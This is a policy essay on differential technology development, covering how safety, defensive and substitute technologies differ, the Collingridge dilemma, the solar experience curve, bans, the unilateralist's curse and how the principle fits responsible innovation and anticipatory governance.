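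Specialists in car safety use distinctions that do not depend on whether a device is part of the car. Hoy, Huang and colleagues (2023) separate technologies that make an accident less likely from those that reduce the loss if one happens. Todt (2009), in *Current Technologies in Vehicle Safety*, groups seat belts, airbags and shock-absorbing structures together as passive systems because they reduce the consequences of a crash instead of preventing it. Both approaches put seat belts and crumple zones in the same group.

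Industrial safety has an older scheme, the hierarchy of controls, whose five tiers are elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. A framework described by Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy (2026) links each tier to what it most directly influences, whether the hazard itself, the likelihood of an accident or the severity of its consequences, which helps explain why some controls work better than others. Substitution in the hierarchy resembles a substitute technology, and protective equipment is usually defensive. But the four definitions contain no ranking, so they give a funder no reason to prefer a substitute to a defence before looking at the particular case.

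Many decisions don't depend on which devices count as part of the car. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was preparing a stricter standard for side impacts, its representative told Automotive Industries that the agency never tells manufacturers which technology to use. It sets a performance goal, which they can meet by strengthening the car's structure or by adding airbags or other devices. An official who sets such a goal can judge how well the car protects people without classifying the technologies it uses.

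The line between safety and defensive technologies would matter to a foundation whose rules allowed it to fund only defensive ones. Whether it could fund seat belts would depend on how the car was described, although the belts would save the same number of lives either way. The foundation probably wants projects that can succeed without help from the maker of the dangerous technology. It would do better to make that the rule, because seat belts usually need the carmaker's help whichever class they belong to.

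### Who has to cooperate

Safety, defensive and substitute technologies tend to depend on different people to act, though this is an inference from their definitions, which do not specify who must act. This difference is the main practical reason for keeping the classes separate, even though the boundaries between them are uncertain.

A safety technology needs the cooperation of whoever develops or controls the risky technology, because nobody else can easily modify it. For example, the owner of a power station has to install and run carbon capture equipment, while most of the climate benefit goes to other people. A government can pay the owner or make capture compulsory, but the history of permissive action links suggests that a mandate may achieve little if the people carrying it out dislike it.

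In the 2022 preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues argue that differential technology development may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. This is more plausible for defensive and substitute technologies than for safety technologies. If a million dangerous machines are already in use, developers of a safety technology have to retrofit each one or wait for the next model, but developers of a defence can start work without modifying any of them.

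Other people can build a defensive technology without permission from the developer of the risky technology. A company that removes carbon dioxide from the air does not have to negotiate with power station operators, and cryptographers can design quantum-safe encryption without help from the makers of quantum computers. This is most valuable when the developer is hostile or unknown. For example, a government can buy masks to protect people from a virus even if the terrorist who made it would never add a safety feature.

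Defensive technologies work only if people use them. *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety* describes widespread apathy and even antipathy towards seat belts in the United States, which it attributes partly to their political history. Americans who did not wear seat belts continued to die in cars that had them. Quantum-safe encryption likewise protects only the organisations that switch to it.

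People may also respond to protection by taking more risks. *Beyond Defensive Technology* suggests that a country with better bunkers might be more willing to start a war, or that its enemies might attack because they fear it will. Economists have long asked the same question about cars, and Hoy and colleagues note a large literature on how seat belts and airbags affect drivers' behaviour. Their own model also considers who buys the protection. If careful drivers value airbags most, a voluntary market will supply them to the drivers who need them least.

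Some defences do harm directly. Early airbags killed some drivers who sat too close to them and some children who were not properly belted, so manufacturers had to redesign them. The European Commission's *eSafety* warns that new in-vehicle technologies can increase the risk of injury as well as reduce it. It adds that some are widely promoted as safety measures although experts are unsure of their effects, while technologies with demonstrated benefits spread more slowly. A funder who supported everything with "safety" in its name would also promote technologies with uncertain effects.

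A substitute has to win users from the technology they already have. It does not need the original developer's help, but the developer may well oppose it. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, and Sandberg attributes the ban largely to lobbying by the dairy industry. Margarine competed with butter rather than addressing its dangers, but a safer product that threatens an established industry is likely to face similar opposition. A substitute also has to compete on price and convenience, as clean energy did when fossil fuels were much cheaper.

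A safer product can increase total harm if people use it more often than the product it replaces. A taser does less harm than a gun, but police officers may use tasers in situations where they would never fire a gun. If each use did a tenth of the harm and officers used tasers twenty times as often as they had used guns, the total harm would double. A funder therefore has to compare the total risk from each technology, including any change in how often people use it, before calling one a substitute for the other.

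Substitutes also appeal only to people who want the benefit of the riskier technology. Someone who hopes to start a pandemic has no use for a vaccine that cannot spread. But scientists who want to protect animals might accept it, and if enough of them did, they would have less reason to publish techniques for making engineered viruses spread. That could make an attack harder even if no attacker switched to the substitute.

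## When can the effects of technologies be foreseen and their order changed?

A funder who wants non-viral vaccines to arrive before transmissible ones must predict what each kind would do and be able to change which comes first. Sandbrink and colleagues say that their approach needs both abilities to be useful in practice, and their 2024 article concludes that "both are sometimes viable". The first requirement is slightly weaker than prediction. They ask for an ability to "anticipate or identify" impacts, so a funder who recognises a harm only after it has begun can still meet it.

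### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that early in a technology's life, people can control it but do not know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Researchers now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

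*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why technologies get harder to control as they spread. A technology's effects become clear only when many people use it, and by then companies and users have an interest in keeping it. Its benefits also tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms are often delayed and spread across everyone. A new technology can therefore have organised supporters years before it has organised opponents.

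The article then argues that the dilemma is less disabling than it looks. A new technology often does harm in a familiar way. Regulators who know what combustion puts into the air can predict much of the damage from a new engine without understanding the engine itself. Control does come, though it tends to come late, as it did with cars.

Nuclear power was Collingridge's leading example of the dilemma, and the article counts it as a success. Nobody can reliably calculate the chance of a reactor accident, but a few competent organisations run the reactors and can build in several layers of protection. The worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and was projected to cause about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. By the article's figures, coal-fired electricity killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone.

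This record is encouraging for technologies that resemble reactors. According to the article, societies have managed other risks less well, including those that depend on how people respond to an innovation and those from broad, loosely defined capabilities. The risks from synthetic biology and artificial intelligence, the two fields in which Sandbrink and his colleagues most want to apply their approach, seem more like these. The article also notes that catching up late works only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

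A technology portfolio offers a way around the second half of the dilemma. Coal was entrenched by the time governments wanted to replace it to protect the climate, but engineers could improve solar panels without first controlling the coal industry. This supports the claim in the 2022 preprint by Sandbrink and colleagues that the principle can still help late in a harmful technology's spread. In the forum post announcing the preprint, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues limit the claim to "some" harmful technologies, and the claim no longer appears in the abstracts of the 2023 revision or the final article. The limit is sensible because acting late means accepting the harm already done, which may be tolerable for air pollution but not for an engineered pandemic.

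Later writers have taken up Collingridge's advice to prefer technologies that let people correct mistakes, but Genus and Stirling think these writers have undervalued other remedies he proposed. One was to keep several technical options open so that a society never depends entirely on one. For example, a system of many small units leaves more choices open than a few large and expensive ones. Paying to keep a substitute in development also keeps options open, and it protects against poor foresight because a funder can do it before knowing whether anyone will need the substitute.

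### When foresight is easier

In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. According to Sandberg, Ufimtsev was told that his work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors saw no reason to block its publication. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing a stealth bomber. Sandberg asks how anyone can hope to judge whether a proposed technology will do more good than harm if Cold War censors could miss the military value of hiding from radar.

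His other example is Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun. When asked whether his gun would make war more terrible, Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. He knew what the gun was for but misjudged how governments would respond to it, whereas the censors failed to see a use.

Sandberg replies that prediction is often unreliable but sometimes easy. He thinks it fairly obvious that solar power is roughly good and that a new, long-lived environmental toxin is roughly bad. The qualifier "roughly" is needed because *The low‐carbon risk society* finds a dozen risk trade-offs in solar energy alone. But a funder choosing between solar and coal only has to know which is worse. Sandberg thinks useful predictions are generally easier under three conditions.

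A technology's risks can sometimes be foreseen because they come from one of its defining features. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so physicists could tell long before anyone built a nuclear weapon that it would be more destructive than a conventional one. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount that he realised this could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. Sandberg makes the same point about research that makes a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible, since the transmissibility is both the aim of the work and the source of the danger.

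Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, because people can extrapolate from earlier versions. The cost of reading DNA has fallen exponentially, so Sandberg infers that it will eventually be almost impossible for people to keep their genomes private. He likewise expects large language models to enable new scams and disinformation by scaling up what earlier language software could do. Extrapolation is little help in predicting an ability that no earlier version had.

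The last condition is that a technology spreads slowly, unevenly or under control, so that people can observe its effects before it is everywhere. Cars spread slowly enough for engineers to study crashes and develop protection. This is learning from experience rather than foresight, and drivers and passengers were hurt or killed in the crashes that engineers learned from. It works better for insidious harms than for catastrophes, because the first catastrophe may be the one people wanted to prevent.

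The censors' mistake seems to count against these conditions. According to Sandberg, the defining feature of the surfaces Ufimtsev studied was that they did not reflect radar, and the military use of this seems obvious, at least in hindsight. The first condition therefore appears to hold, yet officials whose job was to look for military uses did not find one. They may not have understood the physics. They were also judging research that still needed a lot of engineering before anyone could build an aircraft.

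If distance from the finished product was the problem, public funders have reason to worry, because they have the most influence over research in its early stages, when its effects are hardest to foresee. But one famous failure doesn't show how often censors get it wrong, because nobody writes about the papers they rightly let through.

Funders may not need to settle whether a technology is good on balance. Sandberg observes that people often disagree about this and about a technology's consequences, but less about what would make it safer. People who dislike cars and people who love them can both support better brakes. This makes it easier to apply the principle by developing a defence than by delaying a technology, since anyone who delays a technology has to be fairly confident that it is worth delaying.

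### Speeding up a technology: solar power

Governments have occasionally brought technologies forward by many years. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each probably saved a decade or more. He also calls them bad examples, because both were part of arms races and each used a noticeable fraction of a superpower's budget. A defence against a future risk will rarely receive that much funding.

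Solar power is a more useful case. Its supporters originally worried that fossil fuels would run out, and pollution and climate change later gave them stronger reasons. Clean energy was at first too expensive to compete. Solar panels then became cheaper along an experience curve, a regular relationship between a product's price and the total quantity ever shipped. Their price has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of that total.

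After n doublings of total shipments, the price is 0.8ⁿ times the starting price. After ten doublings, total shipments are 1,024 times as large and the price is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the original. If shipments grow exponentially, the doublings come at regular intervals, so the price also falls exponentially over time.

The curve makes early support unusually effective. Suppose manufacturers have shipped one million panels. Shipping another million doubles the total and cuts the price by 20 per cent. The tenth such cut requires another 512 million panels. Each panel is much cheaper by then, but every doubling needs twice as many panels at 80 per cent of the price, so it costs 1.6 times as much as the one before. The tenth doubling therefore costs about 69 times as much as the first. A government can afford the early doublings, when few others want the product, and ordinary customers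 can pay for the later ones.

Sandberg lists several reasons why such curves occur. Workers learn by doing, manufacturers standardise their products and find better methods, and related products share improvements. He also suggests that the curves may arise because engineers make the easiest improvements first and because researchers study the technologies that survived. A funder who picks a defensive technology today cannot assume that it will follow a curve like the one for solar panels.

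#### What did policy cause?

The curve relates price to shipments, and it would look the same whether governments or private customers had paid for the panels. Determining what policy achieved would require an estimate of how many panels people would have bought without it, which Sandberg does not provide.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that policy and the market together produced ten doublings, and that the market alone would have produced six by the same date. Without policy, the price would have fallen to 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent, of its starting level instead of 11 per cent, so most of the fall would have happened anyway. If doublings came every two years, the market alone would have reached the lower price eight years later. Policy would perhaps have changed nothing except this timing, but changing the timing is still the aim of the principle.

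This calculation assumes that shipments caused the whole fall in price. But cheaper panels also sell better, as Sandberg notes, so the fall in price caused some of the shipments. Laboratory research might also have made panels cheaper regardless of how many were sold. If extra shipments by themselves cut the price by only 10 per cent per doubling, a government that paid for ten doublings would reduce the price to 35 per cent of its original level, not 11 per cent.

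Comparing countries would not easily show whether policy brought cheap solar power forward, because manufacturers sell panels across borders and a subsidy in one country makes them cheaper in others. The best evidence in Sandberg's account is the early period, when clean energy was too expensive to compete. Most people who just wanted electricity had no reason to buy it, so those who did must have had another motive. Sandberg also concludes from green technology that competition, shared visions and a general belief in a technology's importance are rarely enough on their own. Policy probably did bring cheap solar power forward, but it is much harder to say by how many years.

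#### Where extra money helps most

The effect of extra funding depends on a technology's stage of development. Some technologies need heavy investment before they improve or spread much, then grow quickly and finally level off, so a small grant may have no visible effect early on. By contrast, research into a new subject often brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. Sandberg therefore expects funders to have the most effect on subjects that few people have studied, on simple technologies and on those that build on an existing design. He adds that being unglamorous is often a good sign, presumably because glamorous subjects would already be funded.

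### Slowing a technology down: the record of bans

Sandberg reviews attempts to restrict technologies over several centuries and finds a mixed record. Two of the more successful attempts targeted nuclear weapons and human cloning. Governments failed to keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret, but they could restrict access to the rare materials and difficult engineering needed to build one. Political pressure on countries that wanted weapons mattered even more than the law. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, and those bans have largely held because hardly anyone wants to clone a person.

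Some attempts to restrict technologies have failed. In the 1990s, the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but encryption is only mathematics and computer code, which people could easily copy across borders as the internet grew. Governments have also spent decades trying to suppress recreational drugs, with perhaps more legal attention than any other kind of crime, but people still make and use them widely.

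Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can impose and enforce them. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. He adds that none of the bans he discusses was completely effective.

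Cloning raises the same difficulty as solar power. If almost nobody wanted the technology, it might have stayed rare without a ban, so the case is weak evidence that bans work. Sandberg's examples are also a selection, not a complete list, so they are better for suggesting reasons than for estimating a success rate.

A ban that some people evade can still serve the principle if it delays the dangerous technology long enough for the protection to arrive. The drug laws failed by that standard because they drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs, while criminals went on inventing new compounds, production methods and smuggling techniques. Sandberg argues that a ban affects researchers more than people who are already breaking the law, because researchers usually work in the open and depend on grants and reputation. A ban on a dangerous field could likewise delay the scientists who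 would have developed the defence more than the people who would misuse the technology.

### The unilateralist's curse and its reversal

Delaying a technology is hard even when everyone who could develop it means well. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone, such as by publishing a secret or releasing an organism into the wild. In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

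In the paper's model, each of N actors estimates the value of the step and takes it if the estimate is positive. The estimate is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the step is harmful and each actor has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that nobody takes it is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one actor does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With ten actors who each have a 10 per cent chance of making the mistake, this is about 65 per cent.

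A good project benefits from the same arithmetic. If ten funders independently consider a valuable defence and each has a 70 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one funds it. Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on the curse, takes this as an argument for differential technology development and for a variety of funders. One willing funder may be enough to start a protective technology, whereas stopping a dangerous one requires everyone to abstain.

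Both results assume that the actors make their errors independently. If all ten relied on the same report and made the same mistake, the chance that somebody took the harmful step would stay at 10 per cent, but the good defence's chance of finding a funder would drop from 97 to 30 per cent. Real funders' errors are probably partly shared, because they read the same journals and often consult the same experts. Ten funders therefore offer less protection against a shared blind spot than they would if their errors were independent.

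The reversal also does not help anyone tell good projects from bad ones. If a supposed defence is harmful and each of the ten funders independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing this, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will fund it. Having many independent funders therefore makes funding more likely both for real defences and for harmful projects mistaken for them. This is an advantage only where funders can recognise a defence fairly reliably, which again requires foresight.

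Starting a project does not ensure that it will be finished. The paper notes that the curse works in reverse when any single party can block an initiative, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. Suppose ten manufacturers must all install a safety technology for it to work, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing. The probability that all ten install it is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Having many possible funders therefore helps most when one organisation can build and use a defence alone.

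#### Reducing the risk of unilateral action

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies for the unilateralist's curse. The actors can share their information before deciding, or vote and respect the result. If they cannot communicate, each can estimate the step's value as if everyone else had judged it more harshly, and set a higher bar for acting. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

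"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" also considers the objection that mavericks have often brought progress against their peers' wishes. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. The paper suggests that people may remember such successes better than the failures, but it accepts that more caution could make things worse where a culture already discourages independent action.

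The principle only requires making the mistake rarer. Suppose the ten actors reconsider the harmful step every year and their errors are independent each time. If each actor has a 10 per cent chance of error each year, somebody takes the step after about a year and a half on average. If better information cuts that chance to 1 per cent, the average wait rises to about ten years. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors persist from one year to the next, but they show how a policy that cannot prevent a technology might still delay it considerably.

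### Which problems can a technology solve?

Even a defence that arrives in time is useless if technology cannot solve the problem. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, scholars of science and technology policy, proposed three rules for recognising problems that technology can solve. Their essay, summarised in Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, compares vaccination with the teaching of reading. The blog post *Three rules for technological fixes* points out that both have been researched extensively, so a lack of effort does not explain why vaccination has progressed so much more.

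1. The technology must largely contain the link between cause and effect that solves the problem. A vaccine does most of the work of preventing a disease by itself, so it succeeds even in a badly run health system. A reading method depends on the teacher, the pupil and the school.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines have always had opponents, but it is hard to argue with a disease that disappears. Nobody has shown with comparable clarity that one way of teaching reading is best.
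3. Research is most likely to make a decisive difference when it improves a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccines have had one for more than two centuries, and it began with folk wisdom and trial and error, without any basic research.

Sandberg adopts all three for differential technology development. He infers that a protective technology should act directly on the problem the other technology causes. For example, if the worry is that a change is irreversible, a simple way to reverse it would clearly help.

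Solar power fits these rules well. A panel generates electricity without burning anything, engineers can measure how much, and manufacturers have improved the same basic product for decades. The nuclear locks discussed earlier fit them less well, because they depended on the officers who used them and nobody can measure their success. Sequencing airport wastewater to find new viruses fits them only in part. It has a technical core, and researchers can check how often it raises a false alarm, but an alarm doesn't prevent infections until officials act on it.

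A project that breaks the rules may still deserve funding, but Sarewitz and Nelson advise governments to treat it as basic research, which may pay off only in the long run and has a significant chance of failing. This is a problem for anyone trying to prepare a defence before a danger arrives, because defences against the newest dangers are the least likely to have an established technical core to build on. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) propose using the rules as a formal screening procedure within a wider process of choosing technologies. This seems better than using the rules alone to decide what to fund.

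### Four ways to change the timing

Sandbrink and his colleagues say their approach might inform government research funding, technology regulation, philanthropic funding of research and development, and corporate social responsibility. These levers differ in how well they can speed up or slow down a technology.

Governments can speed up or slow down research through their budgets. Academic research follows money readily, perhaps too readily in Sandberg's view. New money creates excitement, while threatened cuts meet resistance. Cuts are also easy to get around. In 1996 the United States Congress banned federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, which ruled out most work on embryonic stem cells. Private funders continued to support the work, and some states provided their own money to keep researchers from moving abroad. Cutting funds works best when the research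 is too expensive for anyone else to take over.

Regulation can also reach private companies, and it works best where an activity depends on a few of them. A 2006 US law stopped American banks and credit card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites, without making online gambling itself illegal. Sandberg credits the law with preventing the growth of a market aimed at Americans, although some people evaded it. The rules on synthetic DNA likewise focus on suppliers rather than monitoring every laboratory.

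Governments can also make rules before a technology is used. In 1995 they agreed a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used one on the battlefield. The protocol has had wide support, and interest in such weapons appears to be low. But armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment, which may partly get around the protocol.

Philanthropists cannot forbid anything, so they are mostly limited to speeding up protective technologies or declining to fund dangerous ones. They are well placed to benefit from the reversed curse, because a foundation can back a defence that every government agency has turned down, and it need not persuade voters that the subject is exciting. It may not be able to pay for much more than the start. But if the technology has an experience curve like that of solar panels, the first doublings of cumulative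 production cost the least, and a foundation could bring the price down far enough for governments or customers to take over.

Companies have the most direct control over their own products, so they are well placed to add safety technologies or postpone a risky release. Competition makes this difficult. It made voluntary DNA screening fragile, and a company that pauses its own AI development faces a similar problem. Companies can therefore be relied on most to act responsibly where safety costs little or customers will pay for it. In other cases, a company that wants to be careful has a good reason to ask for regulation that also binds its competitors, as the American DNA manufacturers did.

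## Does the principle fit responsible innovation and anticipatory governance?

Sandbrink and his colleagues presented their principle to scholars of responsible innovation, and it meets some of that field's standards well. A funder worried about one technology can respond by supporting another, an option the field had rarely emphasised. But these scholars also want the public to help decide what research is for, and many of them distrust prediction. The principle does much less to address these two concerns.

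### Responsible innovation and its four dimensions

Lucien von Schomberg and Blok (2020), in *Responsible Innovation (RI) in the midst of an innovation crisis*, describe responsible innovation as central to discussions of science and technology, especially in the European Union. It aims to steer research towards socially desirable ends. René von Schomberg, who worked on research policy at the European Commission, gave the best-known definition. He described responsible research and innovation as a transparent process in which innovators and other members of society respond to one another, so that both the process and the products that reach the market are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

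Responsible innovation requires more than safety. A perfectly safe product could fall short if a closed committee chose it or if it met no real need.

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten made the idea more practical in a 2013 article. They proposed four dimensions, which Disruptor League's *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013) describes as a framework for raising, discussing and responding to questions about responsibility:

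- Anticipation means thinking through what a technology might lead to, including things nobody intends, while people can still change it.
- Inclusion means bringing the public and other affected groups into the discussion early.
- Reflexivity means that researchers and funders examine their own assumptions and purposes, and accept that other people may see the matter differently.
- Responsiveness means being able to change course as a result.

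Owen (2014), in *Towards a Framework for Responsible Innovation*, describes a framework developed for the UK Research Councils that couples anticipation, reflexivity and inclusive deliberation to responsiveness, so that they can influence the direction of innovation. A funder that held thoughtful public meetings and then carried on exactly as planned would defeat the framework's purpose.

The field of responsible innovation is loose enough for almost any proposal about technology to fit somewhere. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues concede in their book chapter *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* that the concept "lacks definition and clarity". About a decade later, Fisher, Smolka and colleagues (2024) reviewed just over 300 articles from the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* in *Responsible innovation scholarship* and still found the concept contested. They list more than sixty related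 ideas, from privacy by design to deliberative democracy, and welcome the variety. The four dimensions are a stricter test of fit than whether a proposal belongs on that list.

### Anticipatory governance

Anticipatory governance has similar aims, and its best-known version comes from American research on nanotechnology. In 2003 Congress passed a law requiring regular public input into decisions about nanotechnology research and requiring the research itself to take account of society's concerns. The National Science Foundation first considered funding one centre to study these questions, at about $13 million, but eventually divided a smaller sum between two. Arizona State University, where the political scientist David Guston works, received $6.2 million.

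Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". That wording recalls Collingridge's worry that control usually comes too late. Guston's *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010) describes three activities that build this capacity.

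Foresight means developing several plausible futures for people to discuss. In one workshop, the centre worked with a laboratory designing a tabletop device that would scan small samples of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appeared. The researchers changed the focus of their work as a result.

Engagement means that researchers and the public learn from each other. In spring 2008 the centre ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement, with lay participants at six locations across the United States. Guston concludes that ordinary citizens can make discerning judgements about emerging technologies. He also acknowledges concerns about the quality of the online sessions and how much time such an intensive exercise takes.

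In integration, social scientists and natural scientists work closely together. One project trained ten doctoral students to conduct twenty studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia. The students were meant to work with the scientists as well as observe them. Guston reports that the scientists became more aware of the choices they were making and changed some of their laboratory practices.

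He argues that the activities depend on one another. A public forum needs scenarios to discuss, and a social scientist in a laboratory needs to know what the public values. His evidence that these methods can influence researchers is encouraging, but it comes from his own centre's work. He does not show that the resulting technologies were safer, which would be much harder to establish.

### One technology at a time?

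Sandbrink and colleagues claim in their 2022 abstract that responsible innovation has "largely focused on shaping individual technologies". Sandberg likewise writes in his chapter that existing frameworks help people consider particular technologies and projects, and that differential technology development adds a way to set priorities across a portfolio.

The field's own examples give some support for this. Owen lists geoengineering, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and finance as areas where people have used the framework, and each is a separate subject. Work inside laboratories is narrower still. One Arizona team joined a research group's meetings five times in a semester to discuss ethics, and the group talked mostly about how it treated its research animals, many of them primates. That question is serious and a laboratory can act on it, but its members are badly placed to notice a danger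 that builds up across hundreds of projects elsewhere, the kind Sandbrink describes in *Panoptic dual-use management*.

Still, the phrase "individual technologies" is slightly inaccurate. Nanotechnology is a loose collection of techniques, and Guston acknowledges the criticism that it is not a distinct thing to govern. His centre also studied how nanotechnology might combine with neuroscience, and worked with planners in Phoenix on scenarios for the whole city.

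Other scholars had gone further and argued for choosing between technologies. Stirling (2014) objects to treating innovation as a race along a single, obviously progressive path. He wants people to explore diverse and uncertain paths together, in ways that deliberately counter the power of established interests. He also complains that regulators conventionally consider only whether a product's direct risks are tolerable, often when it is too late to change much. Following this advice would require comparing technologies, because an existing technology looks different once there are alternatives to it.

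Fisher and colleagues' list contains further precedents, including "grand challenges" and mission-oriented innovation, in which a government chooses a goal and supports whatever might achieve it. Differential technology development is not on the list, but this is only weak evidence that the field had overlooked it, since the list is a sample from one journal and the preprint was less than two years old.

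Unlike a mission, which starts from a benefit that people want, the principle starts from a risk that one technology creates and another might reduce. A government whose mission is to cure inherited diseases would have good reason to support every promising form of gene therapy, including those that use engineered viruses. A funder following the principle would also ask whether better methods for engineering viruses could help someone start a pandemic, and might try to get non-viral methods developed sooner.

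Sandbrink and his colleagues are roughly right about the field's emphasis, but their contribution is narrower than the gap they describe, because others had already proposed steering development toward some technologies over others. The principle adds a focus on how technologies change one another's risks and on which of them comes first.

### More ways to respond, fewer questions about purpose

The principle helps most with responsiveness. Suppose the workshop on the diagnostic device had raised the worry that insurers would use the device's results against people who were still healthy. The laboratory could redesign or abandon the device. A funder with a portfolio could also pay for technology that keeps medical results private, and try to have it ready before the device went on sale. The laboratory might be unable to do that itself.

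Responsiveness also requires people to be able to change their minds, and the principle can make this harder. Sandberg hopes that differential technology development will create path dependencies that reduce risk, so that the safer technology keeps the advantages of arriving first. That is welcome if the funder chose well, but if the favoured technology turns out to have a serious fault, its investors and users will protect it from a better rival. Stirling's preference for keeping several paths open looks like a sensible precaution against this, though it costs more and gives the safer technology less of a head start.

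The principle's definition doesn't specify when a funder should reconsider the order of development. A funder could easily add such a step, for instance by reviewing a substitute's record before each new round of support. Otherwise, the funder would anticipate the effects once and not check later whether it was right.

The principle fits reflexivity less well. Owen and colleagues want people to reflect on the purposes of innovation as well as its products. The principle touches on purpose only when a funder looks for a substitute and must ask what people wanted from the original technology. Even then, the funder usually asks how to supply the same thing more safely. A funder comparing coal with solar power, for example, does not ask whether people should use less electricity.

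Scholars of responsible innovation don't always question the purposes of research either. Urueña (2023), in *Enacting anticipatory heuristics*, examined 17 published exercises in anticipation and found that only five explicitly questioned the social and political purposes of the research. In two of those five, projections about the technology had already limited the discussion, so participants ended up discussing how to promote it acceptably. The principle therefore falls short of the field's ideals on this point, though it may not be far from what the field does in practice.

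### Who decides which risks count?

A funder applying the principle must first name a risk, and people exposed to different dangers will name different ones. Someone whose village regularly catches a disease from bats might think the main danger is a delay to the transmissible wildlife vaccines discussed earlier, while a biosecurity researcher might think it is the vaccines themselves. Both could accept every definition in the principle and still want opposite policies.

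The principle contains no procedure for settling this. In all three versions of their abstract, Sandbrink and colleagues name governments, philanthropists and companies as possible users of the principle. They don't mention the public in any of them, though an abstract leaves out a great deal. Under René von Schomberg's definition, innovation must include an exchange between innovators and society to be responsible.

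Powerful groups may use the principle to protect their own interests. Sandberg observes that established industries often try to block competitors, and often appeal to the public interest when they do. Music and film companies backed bills in the US Congress to outlaw the phonograph and, later, the video recorder. Those bills either failed or led to taxes on recording media, with the proceeds going to the industry. The industry did succeed in stopping consumers from making high-fidelity recordings on digital audio tape. A company today could similarly describe its rival's product as a risk-increasing technology and its own as the safer substitute.

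One answer relies on Sandberg's observation that people agree more readily about what makes a technology safer than about whether it is good. This works for brakes, but less well when people dispute whether there is a danger at all. Sandberg himself cites human enhancement, the subject of Guston's citizens' forum, as a technology that is hard to evaluate because people disagree about values. He adds that even those who share a moral framework may find their assessments too vague to help. In such cases a funder can't avoid discussing values by looking for a protective technology, because people have not agreed on what they need protection from.

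A better answer is to divide the work, so that the funder's staff compare technologies and a wider group decides what to do with the results. In their 2023 revision, Sandbrink and colleagues treat differential technology development as a source of options, which people then consider more broadly. This division seems reasonable, but the funder has to choose a risk before its staff can compare technologies. If the staff considered only pandemics, the wider group would receive a list of ways to prevent pandemics and nothing about the problem it cared about most. The public would therefore have to take part when the funder chooses the risk as well as at the end.

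Critics of anticipatory governance doubt that this would achieve much, because the public knows almost nothing about fields like nanotechnology. The 2008 forum is some evidence against them, although people who agree to spend that much time on a subject may be unusually interested in it. Biosecurity presents a different obstacle, because a meeting about which viruses are most dangerous could inform the people the funder is worried about. Citizens could still discuss whether pandemics matter more than other dangers, and how much medical benefit they would give up to reduce the risk, without hearing anything that would help an attacker. Somebody they trust would have to judge the technical details in private.

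### One predicted future or several possible ones?

Guston distinguishes anticipation from prediction. He traces anticipation to Latin roots that mean taking hold of something beforehand, and connects it with "capability" and "capacity". He wants people to discuss several plausible futures instead of pursuing a single predicted one.

Urueña explains that scholars in these traditions are wary of forecasts because they regard the future as open. They think that governing by prediction makes one future seem settled, discourages people from asking whether they want it, and so helps preserve the status quo. The technology completion conjecture would be an obvious target of this criticism, because if everyone believes that a capability is coming sooner or later, they may discuss only how to prepare for it.

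Sandberg does not draw that conclusion. He writes that even if the conjecture is true, technology is "fundamentally choosable", because there are so many possible inventions that somebody must always decide which to explore. But he and his co-authors do need some foresight, since nobody can sensibly delay a technology without a view of what it would do.

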